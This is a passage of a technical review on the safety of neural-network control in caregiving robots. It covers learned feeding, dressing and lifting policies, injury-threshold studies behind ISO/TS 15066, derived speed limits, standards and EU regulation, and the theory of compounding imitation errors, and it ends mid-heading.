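# Safety and Interpretability of Neural Network Control in Caregiving Robots

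## How care robots learn to move, and why their safety is questioned

Caregiving robots physically help people with activities of daily living, such as eating, dressing, bathing and grooming. Some also lift people or turn them in bed. *OpenRoboCare* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a World Health Organization estimate that about 1.3 billion people live with significant physical limitations, many of whom need this kind of help, and there are far too few trained carers to give it. Engineers long programmed these robots by hand, but they increasingly train neural networks to control them, and this change raises questions about safety.

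A robot arm might bring a spoonful of yoghurt to the mouth of a woman with quadriplegia, who cannot control her arms, legs or trunk. Her neck is weak and there is a headrest behind her head, so she cannot turn away. A camera films her face and sensors in the arm's joints measure its position. Many times a second, a rule that roboticists call the policy converts those readings into the next small movement of the spoon. If the policy is a neural network, it consists of thousands or millions of numbers adjusted during training, and it contains no written instruction such as "slow down near the lips".

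### From demonstrations to a moving spoon

Imitation learning is one way to train such a policy. An operator steers the arm by remote control through a few hundred spoonfuls while a computer records the sensor readings and the operator's movements. Training then adjusts the network until it reproduces those movements from the readings, so if the arm keeps the spoon level, it does so because the operators did. In *Detecting Unsafe Behavior in Neural Network Imitation Policies for Caregiving Robotics*, Tytarenko (2024) trained a simulated feeding arm on 250 such demonstrations.

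Some operators, though, bring the spoon in from the left of the chin and others from the right, and a network that only minimises its average error can learn a path in between that nobody demonstrated. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Dressing in Motion* that the plainer imitation networks in their dressing experiments produced averaged motions of this kind. Their own system uses a diffusion policy, which represents the whole spread of demonstrated movements. The policy starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step, guided by the current sensor readings, until a plausible short plan of movements remains. Because the starting numbers are random, a feeding robot with such a policy can approach the same face in the same position from the left at one meal and from the right at the next.

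The short plan is called an action chunk. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the policy predicts a sequence of movements, the robot carries out only the first part, and the policy runs again on fresh readings. In Sun and colleagues' system, the policy predicts eight steps and the robot carries out four. If the woman coughs just after a chunk begins, the remaining steps still head for where her mouth was, unless another mechanism corrects them. Sun and colleagues built such a mechanism for dressing, a faster correction that tracks the person's arm and shifts the pending movements to follow it.

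Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The policy tries movements, a formula scores them with a numerical reward, and training favours whatever raises the expected total. Trial and error on a patient would be unsafe, so the training happens in simulation. The weak point is the reward formula. If it rewards getting yoghurt into the mouth but has no term for pressure on the teeth, the policy can press on them with any force without penalty.

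Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) describe a case of this in *Into My Arms*, where they trained a humanoid robot to move a simulated person from bed to wheelchair. Their comparison policies earned reward for bringing the body closer to the chair. In five training runs on the longer route, one policy carried the person upside down by the ankles, two flung the person overhead, one flipped the person through a full turn, and one did the job. As part of the remedy, they multiplied the reward for transport by a factor that falls towards zero when the robot's hands and forearms get more than about 30 cm from the body parts they should support. With the remedy in place, the policies from every run carried the person in much the same way.

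A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction ("give her a spoonful of yoghurt") and outputs robot movements. VLAs are attractive because one model can attempt many tasks. According to Agia, the shape and position of objects, the lighting, and even the phrasing of the instruction can still disrupt a VLA's performance.

### When contact is the task

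A bathing robot has to touch the person it washes, whereas an industrial robot traditionally works behind a fence, and its engineers treat contact with a person as a fault.

The difference between useful and harmful contact can be small. In *Deep Predictive Learning with Proprioceptive and Visual Attention*, Miyake, Saito and colleagues (2024) had a robot raise a mannequin from lying to sitting. Changing the mannequin's posture took about 30 newtons of force, roughly the weight of three litres of water, yet a stray push of about 1 newton could shift the 8 kg body out of place. The robot had to touch the mannequin very lightly while sliding a hand under its neck, then apply firm force a few seconds later. Keeping a set distance doesn't help in a task that requires contact, and distance is a crude measure of danger even in other tasks. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*,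 give the example of a robot holding a knife near someone, where the danger depends on which way the blade points.

Around most machinery, a person can step back or hit the stop button as a last safeguard. The woman in the wheelchair can do neither, and she may also move involuntarily. Miller and colleagues cite spasms and tremors as reasons a transfer robot must react to the body it holds.

According to *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022), the automated feeders then on the market all required the user to trigger each bite, which is difficult for people with cognitive disabilities and awkward in company. A robot that timed the bites itself would serve more people, but it would reduce the little control users have, because they could no longer decline a bite by doing nothing.

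### Whom the training data leave out

Wu and colleagues point out that the people who most need learned care robots appear least in the training data. Even general robot data are slow to gather. RT-1, a policy for handling everyday objects, needed about 130,000 demonstrations collected over 17 months. Recording care data is also risky, because an unproven robot has to touch a person each time. Most of the datasets used to train today's VLAs were recorded in rooms with no people in them.

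OpenRoboCare, a caregiving dataset that Liang and colleagues collected from occupational therapists, has 315 sessions and 19.8 hours of data, far less than some general robot datasets. *Exploring Embodied Multimodal Large Models* (2025), a survey, lists one general dataset with 76,000 demonstrations from 564 scenes and another with more than 110,000 robot sequences. OpenRoboCare was carefully designed, with pressure sensors over the whole body, tracking of the therapists' gaze, and tasks chosen with quadriplegia in mind. But it records human hands rather than robot hands, 19 of the 21 therapists were final-year students, and the care recipients were two manikins weighing about 68 and 17 kg.

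Manikins make sessions repeatable and spare patients the inconvenience. *CRAB-H* (2026), a proposal for certifying healthcare robots, adds that they keep patients' personal data out of the recordings. However, manikins cannot help or resist, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, so they do not reproduce reactions such as a patient stiffening when a joint hurts.

Recordings with living people also have gaps. Sun and colleagues trained their dressing policy for human use on 210 demonstrations, all from people who held their arms still, and note that most research on robotic dressing assumes a motionless arm. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a plan for care providers to teach a robot assistive tasks over several visits and for the recordings to be released. These recordings should add realistic tasks and experienced teachers.

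A situation is "out-of-distribution" when it is unlike those in the training data. In a warehouse, such a situation is an unusual event, such as a crushed box or a spill, but in care the difference may lie in the client. Someone whose jaw clenches without warning, or whose shoulder stops halfway up, can differ from everything in the training data from the start of a task. Only tests can show whether a particular policy works for that person, and a good average result on healthy volunteers is not enough.

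### Three concerns, resting on unequal evidence

Tytarenko, whose paper is about programs that halt a failing policy, writes that safety is one of the biggest concerns in caregiving, and a greater one when the policy is a neural network. Such policies, Tytarenko writes, lack interpretability and "become unstable on out-of-distribution data". A diagram illustrates this instability with two demonstrated paths from start to goal. A new path between them causes no trouble because it resembles both. On another path, far from the demonstrations, the policy makes unexpected wrong decisions and fails the task.

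Tytarenko cites only one work for the claim about instability, *The many faces of robustness* by Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), which studies image classifiers, networks that label pictures. The citation is reasonable if the point is that neural networks do worse on unfamiliar images, since a feeding robot has to interpret images too. But a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next, whereas a policy that brings the spoon in two centimetres low changes both the next camera image and the starting point of its next movement. That loop might correct the error or enlarge it, and experiments on still pictures can't show which, so the claim needs evidence from control tasks. Tytarenko does give one example from a simulation, in which the robot arm drops the food and begins to twist during one run.

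"Unstable" also has two meanings here, and they call for different evidence. To a control engineer, a system is unstable when a small deviation from the intended course grows. A feeding arm by Wong, Thamrongaphichartkul and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Based Robotic Feeding Using Dynamic Movement Primitives*, shows what the opposite looks like. Its planned motion obeys

$$\tau \dot{z} = \alpha\,[\beta\,(g - y) - z] + A f(s), \qquad \tau \dot{y} = z,$$

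where $y$ is the position and orientation of the spoon, $g$ the goal at the mouth and $z$ a scaled velocity. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the goal pulls and how heavily the motion is damped, $\tau$ stretches or shortens it in time, and $A$ scales the path to the distance that the spoon has to cover. The term $f(s)$ carries the shape of the path, fitted to one human demonstration. The variable $s$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the movement proceeds, and $f$ vanishes with it. What remains is the equation of a damped spring attached to the mouth, so the planned path settles at $g$ whatever shape it took on the way.

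An ordinary neural policy has no such equation. Miller and colleagues concede that a typical one "offers no certificate" that a small shift in state will not produce an unsafe action. Roboticists use the term "compounding error" when each small mistake by a trained policy takes the robot further from familiar situations and makes another mistake more likely.

The spring can be unsafe too. The camera in Wong and colleagues' system locates the mouth only once, before the arm starts to move. If the woman's head slips sideways after that, the mathematics guarantees only that the arm will move smoothly to her mouth's original position.

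"Unstable" can also mean that a policy's output is erratic. Agia describes policies whose successive chunks contradict each other, so that the robot starts on one course, switches to another and may collide with its surroundings. An arm can move erratically yet stay near the right place, or drift into trouble while moving smoothly. Agia also describes policies that act consistently but stall or wander off. A study that detects one of these faults may miss the others.

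Interpretability is the degree to which a person can examine a policy's internal workings to find out why it chose a movement. It matters to two groups who want different things from it. The first is engineers and certifiers, who want to know why a robot's spoon hit someone's tooth and whether it will happen again. They can read plots and spend weeks investigating. Agia argues that opacity makes it harder to diagnose failures and choose better training data.

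A care recipient wants to know what the robot's arm is about to do early enough to object, and she has perhaps a second to do so. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes a feeding system called FEAST that emphasises transparency towards its users and lets them define their own gestures to control it. A robot could announce every movement in advance even if its makers had no idea why the network chose it. A full map of the network's internal features, if one existed, would not help someone being fed decide in time whether to object. Calling a robot interpretable therefore means little without specifying to whom.

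### Which care robots use neural policies in 2026

Fewer care robots learn their movements than demonstrations might suggest. Wu and colleagues, whose own system applies explicit safety constraints to its skills, find that existing care robots typically owe their reliability to pipelines designed for one task and often one setting. In feeding, for example, Wong and colleagues' arm uses a neural network to find the mouth, but equations and a fixed sequence of phases produce the movement. In FEAST, a language model turns the user's spoken or written requests into edits to a behaviour tree, a human-readable plan of what the robot does and when. Learned movement is also starting to appear, as in *GRITS* (2025), which applies a diffusion policy to scooping food.

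In dressing, the diffusion policy of Sun and colleagues has worked on nine living participants, with a separate limit on force. Researchers have been more cautious about using VLAs in assistive work. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses an off-the-shelf VLA for the long reaching movements and has the user intervene during contact, where such models tend to fail. This is sensible when the user can steer the robot, but it leaves the hardest part of feeding or bathing to the user even when they cannot steer.

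The most ambitious neural control is for lifting and repositioning, on AIREC, a humanoid robot at Waseda University in Tokyo. Miyake and colleagues trained a related robot, Dry-AIREC, by imitation, using nine demonstrations at three bed heights. At heights not used in training, the robot got its hand behind the mannequin's back in 29 of 30 attempts and lifted the upper body in 27. A comparison network, trained without the component that weighs joint angles and forces, failed every reach and once struck the mannequin's head. In *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots* (2025), Idei, Miyake and colleagues then trained one network on both repositioning and wiping, using 18 recorded trials with a mannequin, but tested it only in simulation.

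In the newest result, Miller and colleagues had the robot AIREC lift a mannequin from a bed, carry it to a wheelchair and set it down without human intervention, which they believe no humanoid had done before. The mannequin was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg. The robot replayed movements that the policy had produced in simulation, so the network was not reacting to anything during the lift, and the same replay sometimes failed. To lift a 50 kg person, each shoulder motor would need about 375 newton-metres of torque, but AIREC's are rated at 220. Older Japanese robots such as RIBA lifted living people from bed to chair between 2006 and 2015. They followed predefined trajectories, with a caregiver beside them to lift the legs and adjust the motion to each person.

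## Injury measurements and the safety rules built on them

The bruise a robot's arm leaves depends on how hard the arm presses, over what area and for how long, whether a fixed program or a neural network controls it. Researchers can measure all of these on living people, and the safety rules for robots near people start from such measurements. The best-known limits are in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in 2016. It applies only to industrial robots working alongside people, though its principles can be useful elsewhere (ISO, 2016). It is therefore unclear how far the limits apply to a feeding robot.

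### Pressing on volunteers until it hurts

The specification limits both force and pressure (force divided by contact area). The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study funded by Germany's statutory accident insurers, the DGUV. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. They increased the force steadily until the volunteer felt the pressure turn into pain. At the chewing muscle, the only test point on what the specification calls the face, the median pain threshold was 15 newtons, about the weight of a litre and a half of water. The most sensitive tenth of volunteers felt pain by 9 newtons, and the least sensitive tenth only above 26. The probe left 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements.

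The force limits have a weaker basis. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) traces them to a survey of 180 publications, and they mark the onset of very slight injury, not of pain. The survey yielded a limit of 65 newtons for the face, more than four times the Mainz median. Part of that gap comes from the Mainz probe, which had a contact area of about 2 square centimetres, while the force limits are meant mainly for broad or padded surfaces. The specification doubles both the force and pressure limits for brief impacts on most of the body, because tissue tolerates short loads better, but it does not raise them for the head or face.

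The pressure limits are also less cautious than the term "pain threshold" suggests. Each limit is the third quartile of the volunteers' thresholds, so three in four volunteers had begun to feel pain by the time the pressure reached it.

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, aimed to replace the borrowed force values with measured ones. Their 112 volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense up before a blow. To test slow pinching, an operator turned a crank that pushed the probe forward by one millimetre per second, while the volunteer held a switch that released it. To test impacts, the team swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg at the same spot, slightly faster each time, until the volunteer said stop. For the chewing muscle, they propose limits of 40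 newtons for pinching and 70 newtons for impact, again at the third quartile.

They also doubt the Mainz pressures. Using the same type of probe on a control group of 11 people, they found a 90th percentile of 49 newtons per square centimetre at the abdomen, compared with 335 in the Mainz study. The Mainz team had measured a force of only 36 newtons there, and a soft belly spreads the load, so a peak pressure of 335 is hard to believe. The control group was small, but Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men, and their results, in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, are much closer to the lower figures.

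### From a force to a speed

A robot's controller can't predict how hard a collision will be, but it can limit the robot's speed. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit from a simple model in which the robot is a mass $m_R$ moving at speed $v$, the body part is a mass $m_H$ at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness $k$.

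The spring is most compressed at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that speed is $m_R v/(m_R+m_H)$. The kinetic energy missing at that moment has gone into the spring:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R+m_H}.$$

Here $F$ is the peak force on the tissue and $\mu$ is called the reduced mass. Setting $F$ to the permitted force and solving for speed gives

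$$v_{\max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for each body region. For the face, these are a force limit of 65 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 4.4 kg. Zanella and colleagues use a Franka Panda, a common research arm, with an effective mass of 5.545 kg when it carries no tool. The reduced mass is then 5.545 × 4.4 / 9.945, or 2.45 kg, and the speed limit is 65 / √(2.45 × 75,000), or 0.15 metres per second.

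That assumes the head can recoil, but the woman in the wheelchair has a headrest behind hers. If her head can't move, $m_H$ is effectively infinite, $\mu$ becomes the robot's full 5.545 kg, and the limit falls to 0.10 metres per second. The same calculation for three other body regions shows how much stricter the limit is for the face.

| Body region | Permitted force, clamped (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Body mass (kg) | Speed limit, free to recoil (m/s) | Speed limit, clamped (m/s) |
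|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 30 | 3 | 1.24 | 0.37 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 40 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.34 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 35 | 40 | 1.02 | 0.48 |

The recoil column uses the doubled force for every region except the face. A dressing robot could therefore move a sleeve along a free arm about eight times as fast as a feeding robot could approach a free head.

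Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification because its collision model does not account for body parts that cannot move. For a clamped face, it would still permit this arm to move at 0.15 metres per second, at which the predicted peak force is about 98 newtons, 50% above the limit. A heavier robot would have to move more slowly. For example, a humanoid with a hypothetical but plausible effective mass of 50 kg would have to slow to about 0.03 metres per second near a clamped face.

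### What the limits permit at the mouth

Ten centimetres per second is a tolerable speed for a spoon, which would cover the last 30 centimetres in three seconds. The clamped limit drops to 6 centimetres per second with the 40 newtons that Behrens and colleagues propose, and to about 2 with the Mainz median of 15 newtons. At the lowest of these speeds, the spoon takes 13 seconds to cover the same distance, so the choice of pain threshold can affect whether the food stays warm through the meal.

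Stopping an arm in time is harder than moving it slowly. In the model, the force on the face reaches 65 newtons after less than a millimetre of compression, a distance that an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second covers in about 9 milliseconds. A policy that receives 30 camera images a second gets a new one only every 33 milliseconds. Behrens and colleagues acknowledge that real cheeks are not simple springs, so the exact distance means little. Even so, a neural policy that relies on camera images of the face is too slow to protect against a hard contact. The protection has to come from a low speed, a yielding arm or a fast force sensor.

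These calculations don't cover sharp tools. According to Behrens and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 does not permit sharp shapes on a collaborative robot's surface, and their own probes were rounded or padded. Applying the face's pressure limit of 110 newtons per square centimetre to a fork tine with a one-square-millimetre tip would allow about 1 newton. But nobody in these studies measured pain with such a point, and a razor cuts by sliding, which a pressure limit doesn't address.

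The limit measured on the chewing muscle also doesn't cover feeding, because a spoon touches the lips, teeth and tongue. Behrens and colleagues caution that their limits hold only for the spots they tested, because sensitivity varies even within a small area. The data are even worse for shaving the throat. The study's doctors feared that testing the neck muscle could harm nearby nerves and forbade it, so the team estimated that limit by multiplying the temple's by 1.2.

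Industrial practice avoids the problem by keeping robots away from the head. DGUV tells designers to lay out the workplace so that head contact is ruled out, even under foreseeable misuse, and never to allow contact with the eyes or larynx. Slides by Fraunhofer IFF (2019), where Behrens works, also mark impacts to the head and neck as not allowed. An engineer who followed this guidance strictly could not build a feeding robot.

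### Healthy, of working age and often male

These measurements include almost none of the people care robots are meant to serve. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) reports that the Fraunhofer team first rejected volunteers beyond employable age, and that doctors then excluded anyone with a condition that might cause complications or distort the results. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, tested 40 healthy men. These choices were reasonable for a study of factory work, and it would be hard to justify hurting frail patients to collect this data. DGUV warns that the Mainz results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people".

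Age made little difference to pain in the Mainz study, but its oldest volunteer was 66, and pain is not the same as damage. McCalden, McGeough and colleagues (1993), in *Age-Related Changes in the Tensile Properties of Cortical Bone*, pulled apart samples of thigh bone from 47 people who had died between the ages of 20 and 102. Strength fell by about 5 per cent per decade. The energy that the bone absorbed before breaking fell by about 12 per cent per decade, which adds up to a loss of 40 per cent or more over four decades. Osteoporosis lowers this energy further. Old skin is thinner and can tear when something drags across it, as a washing robot mostly does, but the crank-driven probe in the Fraunhofer study measured only force straight into the skin.

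A pain limit protects people only if pain begins at a load well below the one that causes injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings from healthy volunteers that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the load at which pain begins. The margin may be much smaller in someone with very thin skin, and a person with a spinal cord injury may feel no pain below the injury. The effect of body weight is also uncertain. Behrens and colleagues treat it as minor, but *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* cites evidence that obese people have significantly lower pain thresholds.

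The model also leaves out duration. It describes a collision lasting a fraction of a second, whereas a lifting robot may hold someone under the thighs for minutes. Zanella and colleagues find that current standards contain little about sustained contact, which can strain muscles and joints at forces that would pass any collision test.

### Three standards and an unfinished draft

ISO has a separate standard for care robots, ISO 13482. The 2014 edition, still the current one, covers three types: mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. Makers must first design out hazards, then add protective measures against those they can't eliminate, and finally inform users of any remaining risks. ISO (2014) intends the standard for users of any age or capability, a range the pain studies don't cover. A maker can therefore follow the standard and still have no measured force to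 use for an 85-year-old's forearm.

ISO registered the final draft of a revised standard for formal approval in July 2025 but had not published it by June 2026. The new edition covers service robots in general, including commercial ones, rather than only personal care robots. According to ISO, it addresses physical contact between people and robots and expands the material on functional safety, meaning the reliability of the parts that keep a machine safe. It excludes medical applications, so the maker of a feeding arm sold as a medical device would have to use a different standard.

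ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. It is the first major revision since 2011, according to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. Zanella and colleagues report that the new edition keeps the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged, including the doubtful pressure limits. It also drops the idea of a "collaborative robot". Only an application, meaning a particular arm using a particular tool for a particular job, can now count as collaborative. Care would benefit from the same principle, because an arm that is harmless when holding a sponge may be dangerous when holding a razor.

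Robots that must balance need different rules because cutting the power, the usual emergency measure, stops a wheeled arm but makes a two-legged robot fall over, perhaps with a person in its arms. ISO is drafting a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company preprint that promotes its own certification scheme, lists the standard as a committee draft, which is an early stage.

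Research has not closed these gaps. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most concern physical safety, and fewer deal with cybersecurity, standards or ethics. Sárosi finds that work on the key standards lags behind the technology.

### When the user has to switch off the oven

Contact is only one hazard. Menon's *Considering human/machine interactions* gives guidance on Care-O-bot, a mobile home assistant that reminds people to take their medicine and warns them when they have left an appliance on. Its designers aim for "reablement", which means helping people do things themselves instead of doing things for them. So the robot tells the user when the oven has been left on, and the user has to switch it off.

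A hazard analysis follows such a chain link by link. The first and last rows below go beyond Menon's own example.

| What has to happen | How it can fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects that the oven is on | A sensor fails or something blocks its view | A second sensor on the oven |
| The user pays attention to the warning | Too many interruptions have led the user to ignore the robot or switch it off | Fewer routine reminders, slower approaches, quieter alerts |
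| The user believes the warning | The user is sure the oven is off | A robot that has kept the user's trust |
| The user switches the oven off | The user cannot get up, or forgets on the way | An automatic cut-off or a call to a carer |

Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot gives a warning in 99 of every 100 cases where an oven is left on, and the user acts on 80 per cent of warnings. The user would switch off about 79 ovens, and a perfect detector would raise that only to 80. Increasing the user's willingness to listen would help more. Menon therefore suggests that when trust is low, the robot should skip or delay reminders that are not critical to safety, such as offers of food or drink.

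That remedy creates its own hazard. Offering water is routine for most people but not for someone prone to dehydration, and a quieter alert is no use to someone hard of hearing. The analysis has to start from what a particular person can do, though removing the user's part for everybody would defeat the worthwhile aim of reablement. Feeders that wait for the user to trigger each bite divide the work similarly, and they don't protect someone who triggers a bite and then starts to cough.

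### Why a force limit suits any controller

Force limits are practical because an inspector can check them without understanding the robot's software. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021), a protocol from a European project on robot safety, describes the test. The tester mounts a measuring device on a stiff frame. The device has a plate on a spring as stiff as the body part it represents, with padding for the flesh, a force sensor behind and a pressure-sensitive film in front. The real robot, fitted with the tool it will use, then runs into the device, and it fails if the peak force or pressure exceeds the limit. The tester repeats this for every hazardous situation and every tool.

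Before the test, the tester switches off anything that reduces the impact but is not a certified safety function. To pass, the robot therefore can't rely on a neural policy that has learned to slow down near faces, only on a separate limiter that caps speed and force whatever the policy commands. DGUV expects such safety functions to meet category 3 and performance level d of ISO 13849-1. Roughly, this means that a single fault must not disable the protection, and dangerous failures must be rarer than one in a million hours.

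The tester is also supposed to pick the point on the robot's path where a collision is most likely. This part of the protocol is harder to apply to a diffusion policy, which may take a new path at every meal. The tester can instead use DGUV's fallback and assume the worst case, a collision anywhere the arm can reach, at the highest speed and force the limiter allows. The result then holds for any policy, including a retrained one, as long as the limiter, the arm and the tool stay the same.

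A requirement on behaviour, such as "do not offer a spoonful while she is still chewing", is harder to verify. An engineer would have to define chewing in terms of camera images, for every face, beard and kind of lighting, and the network contains no line of code for the rule that could be inspected. Testers therefore have to rely on trials. If a policy fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million hours, testers need about three million hours without a failure. A thousand robots feeding people for three hours a day would take 1,000 days to accumulate that. Retraining the policy means starting the trial again, and the calculation assumes that future users resemble those in the trial.

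Eide and Holt make the related point that the ISO standards test collision forces and emergency stops but not judgement. They have a product to sell, but their description of the standards is accurate. They cite ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark on which leading AI models of 2025 all broke safety constraints, such as a particular robot's force limits, in at least 30 per cent of cases. Newer models may do better, but the benchmark would still give a failure rate on chosen scenarios, not a cap that holds in every scenario.

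The force cap leaves out many hazards. A robot that never presses harder than 5 newtons can still tip hot soup into the mouth of someone who is coughing. Force limits are the part of safety that engineers know how to certify, but they may not be the most important part for feeding.

### What EU law asks of a learned safety function

In the European Union, machinery makers still work under a directive from 2006. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027 and explicitly covers machine learning. If a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function, the maker can no longer certify it without an independent body. Makers must also keep such machines within a defined task and movement space, record data on safety-related decisions, and make it possible to correct the machine at any time. Where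 relevant, the machine must communicate its planned actions to its operators, including "what it is going to do and why". It is feasible for a neural policy to communicate what it will do, but explaining why is an open research problem.

How much of this applies to a feeding robot depends on two details. First, the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so a maker could argue that a network no longer evolves once its training ends in the factory. Second, the independent check covers only learned systems that perform a safety function. If a conventional limiter controls the spoon's speed and force, the learned policy that steers the spoon can be exempt. This gives makers a sensible reason to keep neural networks out of the safety function. It also means that the network's worst decisions, including the one involving the soup, may get no independent scrutiny unless the maker's own risk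 assessment identifies them.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs independent assessment under certain other EU laws, including machinery law. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, test for accuracy and robustness, and train on data that sufficiently represent the people concerned. It would be hard to argue that recordings of manikins and healthy volunteers meet this last requirement. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment effective 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. How far the amended Act will apply directly to machinery is a separate question, since the Machinery Regulation now has its own AI requirements.

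## Theory: how small errors of a trained policy grow

A force limiter caps the harm from a single movement, but it does not affect how often a trained policy moves badly or whether one bad movement leads to another. Theorists have studied how one error leads to another since at least 2010. Their results concern imitation learning in general rather than care, and usually apply to invented systems simple enough to analyse. They help explain why a policy that copies its demonstrations almost perfectly can still go badly wrong when it runs by itself.

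### One mistake in a hundred

Because a policy's movements determine what it senses next, one mistake can lead to others. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the resulting loss in performance.

Suppose that a spoonful takes 20 seconds and the policy makes ten decisions a second, so the task has $T = 200$ steps. Each step costs something between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as a step can be). Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the policy departs from what the operator would do, in a situation that the operator would have met at step $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these chances. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the operator would have done, so it is still in familiar situations. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. From then on, the argument assumes the worst and charges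 the full cost of 1 for every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\, T \;=\; T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the operator's.

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost is at most 40. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ the formula gives 400, but the whole task can't cost more than 200, so the bound no longer rules anything out. It is empty for any policy that errs more than once in 200 steps. A direct calculation for a task in which the first mistake ruins every later step is less crude, though still grim:

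| Chance of a mistake per step | Expected cost if mistakes stay separate | Expected cost if the first mistake ruins the rest | Bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 19 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 114 | 400 |

*Imitation Learning*, lecture notes by Vodrahalli (2017), gives a theoretical example of such a task. A learner sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons. After the first round, the correct button depends on both the picture and the previous press. A learner that presses the wrong button once and then follows the rule perfectly is wrong in every later round. It would need to make a second mistake to start pressing the correct buttons again, but the expert made no mistakes for it to copy.

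Vodrahalli calls the example contrived, and a feeding arm that strays by five millimetres can usually recover. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading $T$ as the number of steps over which a mistake can still have effects, rather than as the length of the task. On that reading, if an arm returns to a fixed starting pose after each spoonful, $T$ is much shorter than the length of the meal.

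### Asking the expert for corrections

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the standard remedy, DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The operator first demonstrates the task, and a policy is trained on the recordings. The policy then controls the robot while the operator indicates, at every step, the movement they would have made. The computer records these movements, but the robot does not carry them out. The policy is trained again on all the recordings so far, and the cycle repeats. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's mistakes lead to and the movements the operator would make to recover from them.

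The bound then improves from $T^2\epsilon$ to roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong movement can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If $u$ is at most 5, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 gives a bound of 10 instead of 400. This comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because $\epsilon$ now includes mistakes in the awkward situations, which may be harder to learn.

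Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A controller trained only on a human's laps kept falling off, however many laps they added, because the laps were all alike and did not show how to recover. Bagnell puts the rate at three or four falls per lap. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the controller stopped falling. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., a controller trained only on an expert's play got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. Recordings of a carer who steers a spoon skilfully have the same kind of gap, since none of them show a spoon wedged against a cheek.

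DAgger needs failures to happen before an expert can correct them. The kart had to drift towards the edge before anyone could show it the way back. Similarly, an unfinished feeding policy has to press a spoon into someone's gum before the expert's recovery can be recorded, and the policy is at its worst in the early rounds. Ross and colleagues let the expert share control at first, but their guarantee requires the expert's share to shrink towards zero. The guarantee also depends on the expert being able to recover. If food has gone into the patient's airway, moving the spoon can't remove it, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is back to $T^2\epsilon$. Collecting such failures on care recipients would be unacceptable. Researchers can collect them on a mannequin or in simulation, but those corrections don't show how to respond when a person flinches.

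### Errors that have a size

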